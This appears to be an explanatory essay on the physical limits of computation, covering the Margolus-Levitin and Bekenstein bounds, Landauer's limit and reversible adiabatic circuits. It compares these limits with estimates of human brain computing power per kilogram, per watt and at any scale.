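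Bostrom used the estimate to argue that an advanced civilisation could simulate all of human history. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second per brain, and reported 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The correct product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, 15 times his figure. The error does not affect his argument, because the planet-mass computer would still finish in at most 15 millionths of a second.

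### The quantum limit on speed

Physicists have also looked for limits that hold for any machine. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued that a system with energy E can process at most E/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², so its limit is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, as Lloyd (2000) notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

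Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a limit that avoids this problem. To compute, a machine has to change from one state into another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. They showed that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least this long to do so:

shortest time = πħ ÷ 2E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second. Lloyd applied this to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre:

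- E = mc² = 1 × (3.00 × 10^8)² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules
- 2E/(πħ) = 1.8 × 10^17 ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10^-34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

This limit is exactly four times Bremermann's figure and does not depend on how the machine is organised. Dividing the same energy among twice as many logic gates makes each gate half as fast, so the total rate stays the same.

Lloyd's operations are elementary steps such as flipping one bit. An 8-bit FLOP takes perhaps a few thousand of them, which would lower the result to about 10^47 FLOP/s.

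### Why the ultimate laptop is not a computer

The calculation assumes that all of the kilogram's energy goes into computing, but in an ordinary object nearly all of that energy is held in the mass of the particles. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd defines E more carefully as the energy above the system's lowest possible state. Releasing all of mc² would require turning every proton and neutron into radiation, and even a hydrogen bomb converts less than 1% of its fuel's mass into energy.

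A litre holding this much energy as radiation would be at about 590 million kelvin. Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". The radiation would press outwards with about 3 × 10^19 newtons per square metre. Sandberg estimated in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) that diamond collapses at 1.6 × 10^11 newtons per square metre, so the pressure would be nearly 200 million times what diamond can bear.

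The machine would also have to correct its errors, which means sending the unwanted information out through its surface as heat. Lloyd calculated that the surface could release information only fast enough to correct about one error for every ten billion operations. Even then, the machine would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would use up its mass in less than a billionth of a second unless something replaced the energy.

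A limit for matter that stays solid is more informative. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg explains that an element made of molecules cannot switch more than about 10^15 times per second, because the energy needed would break its chemical bonds. This is consistent with the Margolus-Levitin formula, which gives a minimum energy of 1.7 × 10^-19 joules per element at that rate, about a quarter of the energy in a strong bond. A kilogram of matter has about 10^25 nuclei. If each stored one bit and switched 10^15 times per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second, which is Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

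Heat would keep the kilogram from reaching even that rate unless nearly every operation was reversible. If every operation instead erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times as much power as humanity uses.

### Limits on memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E,

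bits ≤ 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2)

Bekenstein's bound for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. This adds little to Lloyd's analysis, because he found that a litre of radiation with the same energy can hold only 2 × 10^31 bits. Reaching Bekenstein's bound would require compressing the kilogram into a black hole, which would reduce the radius and therefore the bound. The black hole would hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or 4.8 petabytes, which is less than the LineShine supercomputer's memory. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

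Freitas describes a memory tape, proposed by Drexler, that would store about 10^22 bits per cubic centimetre in the pattern of hydrogen and fluorine atoms along a molecule. At that density, the 59 to 590 terabytes that the brain's synapses might hold would fit in a speck less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. DNA, which every cell already makes, stores about a tenth as much per cubic centimetre, so the brain's low storage density comes from its synapses rather than from a limit of biological molecules. However, cells take far longer to read and rewrite DNA than a synapse takes to respond to a spike.

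### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid them in any calculation:

- It runs the program in reversible steps and keeps a record of whatever would normally be lost.
- It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
- It runs the program backwards, which clears the record by undoing each step.

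Only the input and the answer remain. The method roughly doubles the number of steps, and the record can use a lot of memory. Later versions undo parts of the record along the way, so a computer needs only somewhat more memory and time than usual.

A reversible program saves energy only on hardware that can recover what each step used. In an ordinary chip, a transistor suddenly connects a wire to the power supply, and the current heats the wire and the transistor as it rushes in. This wastes ½CV² joules, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage, whatever the resistance. In an *adiabatic* circuit the supply raises its voltage gradually, so the current stays small. If R is the resistance and the voltage takes a time T to rise, the heat is about

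(RC ÷ T) × CV²

If a power supply raises its voltage gradually over 100 times RC (the circuit's resistance times its capacitance), charging the circuit loses a fiftieth of the energy that ordinary charging loses. The supply later lowers its voltage just as gradually and takes most of the charge back. Doubling the time halves the heat per operation, so slower reversible computers use less energy.

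Saving energy this way requires more hardware. If a designer builds 100 times as many circuits and runs each at a tenth of the speed, each operation takes a tenth of the energy, and the machine does ten times as much work on the same power. This is poor value while chips cost far more than their electricity, as the H100 did in 2023. Transistors also leak a little current constantly, so at very low speeds, slowing a real chip further no longer reduces the energy lost per operation.

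*RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, points out that charge can flow back to the supply only along a path that the circuit's stored values keep open. If the circuit discards a value instead of undoing the step that produced it, it loses the whole switching energy, which in today's chips is far above the Landauer limit. This partly supports Cannell's reply to DaemonicSigil that ordinary chips can't recover the energy they put into a bit. A fully reversible chip could, but it would need extra wires and steps to undo its work. For each circuit, *RENESIS* weighs that overhead against the energy saved. The best candidates are repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, which describes the multiplications in a neural network fairly well.

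Reversible chips are still experimental. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips with ordinary transistors. Lloyd reported in 2000 that reversible circuits lost considerably less energy than conventional ones. The power supply is now a large part of the problem. An adiabatic chip takes in about as much power as an ordinary one and returns most of it, so the saving depends on how well the supply can store and reuse the returned energy. If the supply loses a tenth of the energy in each cycle, the chip can be at most ten times as efficient as an ordinary one. Nearly all the test chips relied on conventional coils outside the chip to store and reuse energy. These results don't show that a large reversible processor could approach the Landauer limit, let alone go below it.

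Even a perfect reversible machine must use some energy to correct errors. Correction can turn many different wrong states into the same right one, which erases information and uses at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit erased. Higher energy barriers between a bit's two states can make errors very rare, because the chance that heat flips the bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At room temperature a barrier of 10^-19 joules gives a chance of about 3 × 10^-11, and doubling the barrier reduces it to about 10^-21. Higher barriers need not waste energy in a reversible machine, as DaemonicSigil argued, but they can't prevent errors caused by cosmic rays and faulty parts.

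A mind also has to discard most of what it senses, but this could take very little energy. Bostrom estimated that human senses can deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second, and erasing that many bits each second at the Landauer limit takes 3 × 10^-13 watts.

### Comparison per kilogram

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 7 × 10^14 per kilogram.

| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Multiple of the brain |
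|---|---|---|
| Human brain, at Carlsmith's central figure | 7 × 10^14 | 1 |
| Drexler's processors, without cooling or power supply | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Ordinary matter, at Lloyd's limit | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| Matter converted entirely to energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 8 × 10^35 |

The two limits are 25 and almost 36 orders of magnitude above the brain's estimated computing power. Counting FLOP instead of elementary operations reduces each gap by three or four orders of magnitude, and using 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain reduces it by two more. These uncertainties hardly matter, because even the smaller gap would still be 19 or 20 orders of magnitude.

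The comparison means little in practice, though, because no one could keep such a machine running. Even a kilogram of Drexler's processors would draw 600 megawatts, about half as much as the Colossus 2 data centre.

### Comparison per watt

The margin is much smaller when both sides get the brain's 20 watts. Sharma put the gap between the brain and the Landauer limit at about six orders of magnitude, but warned that the limit counts single bits, and one FLOP involves many of them. Allowing for this gives a range of results:

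| Machine at room temperature on 20 watts | FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best silicon, from Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.4 × 10^16 | 24 times | 1/4 |
| Drexler's processors | 3 × 10^17 | 300 times | 3 times |
| Landauer limit, 3,000 bits erased per FLOP | 2 × 10^18 | 2,000 times | 20 times |
| Landauer limit, 8 bits erased per FLOP | 9 × 10^20 | 900,000 times | 9,000 times |

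The last row assumes that a circuit erases only the information missing from its answer, which requires reversible steps inside each multiplication. Ordinary irreversible logic is closer to the row above. The advantage of irreversible logic over the brain is therefore about three orders of magnitude at most if the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and about one if it takes 10^17.

Cooling a computer on Earth doesn't reduce the total energy it needs. At 3 kelvin the Landauer limit is a hundredth of its value at room temperature, but a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved. Only a computer far from any star could get rid of its heat at 3 kelvin without a refrigerator.

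A reversible machine has no fixed limit of this kind. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle thought that nearly reversible operation could reduce the energy per instruction in Drexler's design by a further factor of at least 100. On 20 watts, that would allow 3 × 10^19 instructions per second, 300 times Carlsmith's highest figure for the brain. The machine would have to run more slowly and would need many more processors, but these are so small that a million times as many as in the 20-watt version would weigh only about 30 grams.

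### Comparison for a system of any size

Total performance depends on how much power a system can get, how it loses heat, and how long signals take to cross it. If hardware and brain tissue could use the same total power, the comparison would depend only on performance per watt. Humanity's whole energy supply, about 2 × 10^13 watts, could run a trillion brains, or enough of Drexler's processors to match 300 trillion brains, assuming each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

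Hardware can lose heat more easily because it can run hotter. A solid sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface has a maximum radius of

R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 (the Stefan-Boltzmann constant), T is the temperature in kelvin and P is the heat produced per cubic metre. With a brain's heat output and temperature, R is 11 centimetres. At 1,000 kelvin it is 12 metres, and *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives 2 kilometres for material close to melting at 3,600 kelvin. Pumped coolant allows larger systems of both kinds, but it needs room for pipes and somewhere to release the heat.

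Gravity also limits the size of solid hardware. Sandberg calculated that a diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, about 1.5 times the Earth's. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross it, about as long as a signal takes to travel between distant regions of a human brain and back, so a machine that size could think as one unit at a human pace. If all its parts had to work together within 10^-15 seconds, the shortest switching time that chemical bonds allow, a machine could be only 0.3 micrometres wide.

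Sandberg suggested that a large mind could be organised in levels, with small, fast parts doing most of the computation and slower ones coordinating them. Human brains work somewhat like this, since reflexes and much of perception finish before a person is aware of them.

Hardware has its clearest advantage in a single mind whose parts must exchange signals quickly. With the fastest known axons, at 200 m/s, tissue that meets Bostrom's 10-millisecond requirement can be a metre across, enough for about 370 brains. Together they would perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's central figure. With optical fibre, the system could be 1,050 kilometres across. A sphere of that size could radiate 1.6 × 10^15 watts at room temperature, enough for Drexler's processors to execute 3 × 10^31 instructions per second, nearly 14 orders of magnitude more than the tissue.

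### Upper bounds and buildable machines

Lloyd's limit alone can't support Bostrom's claim, because it depends only on the energy in a system's mass and so is the same for a kilogram of brain tissue as for a kilogram of hardware. The formula gives a 1.4-kilogram brain a limit of 7.6 × 10^50 operations per second, which is higher than the limit for the one-kilogram laptop.

Lloyd also wrote that there was no guarantee any machine could come near the limit, however ingenious designers became. He pointed out that some small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy involved, which is only the tiny amount with which a magnetic field acts on each nucleus. These computers are still far slower than a laptop.

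The claim therefore has to rest on what people can build with each substrate. It needs a lower bound on what hardware can achieve and an upper bound on what tissue can. *Nanosystems* has an appendix on the difference between these kinds of bounds, and Bostrom recognised it in 2003. He mentioned Lloyd's figure but based his argument on the much lower figures for known designs, since a civilisation could reach those without any new physics.

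The upper figures for tissue come from how neurons work. Neurons need liquid water and moderate temperatures, their spikes last about a millisecond, and axons thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre become unreliable. Engineers could change the tissue's size and cooling, but if they replaced the spikes with signals a million times faster, the result would hardly count as neural tissue.

Drexler's design sets a lower bound on what hardware can achieve only if it would work, and nobody can yet make its parts. Machines already built provide firmer evidence. Transistors can switch in a few trillionths of a second, signals in optical fibre travel a million times faster than in any axon, and data centres can draw more than a gigawatt. Colossus 2 has a peak of 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is nearly 8,000 times the rate of the metre-wide brain if a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or nearly 80 times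 if it performs 10^17.

Colossus 2's lead in communication is much less certain. If its speed at following connections, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), grew in proportion to its number of chips, it would reach about 7 × 10^16 TEPS, 180 times the record from Dallas. By AI Impacts' figures, the largest fast-acting brain, equivalent to 370 human brains, would reach between 7 × 10^15 and 2 × 10^17 TEPS. Colossus 2 could therefore be anywhere from ten times as fast as that brain to about a third as fast. Better links between chips could make the hardware faster without new physics, whereas the brain in this comparison already has the fastest axons known.

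Biology could compare better with digital hardware if "biological computing substrates" included anything cells can make, and not just neurons. DNA stores information almost as densely as Drexler's tape, and the machinery that builds proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer limit. Engineered cells might compute with molecules and use far less energy per operation than a neuron. But their signals would have to diffuse through water. A small molecule takes about a fifth of a millisecond to diffuse one micrometre and, because the time grows with the square of the distance, nearly three minutes to diffuse a millimetre. Molecular computing in cells could therefore reduce hardware's advantage in energy and memory, but not in speed.
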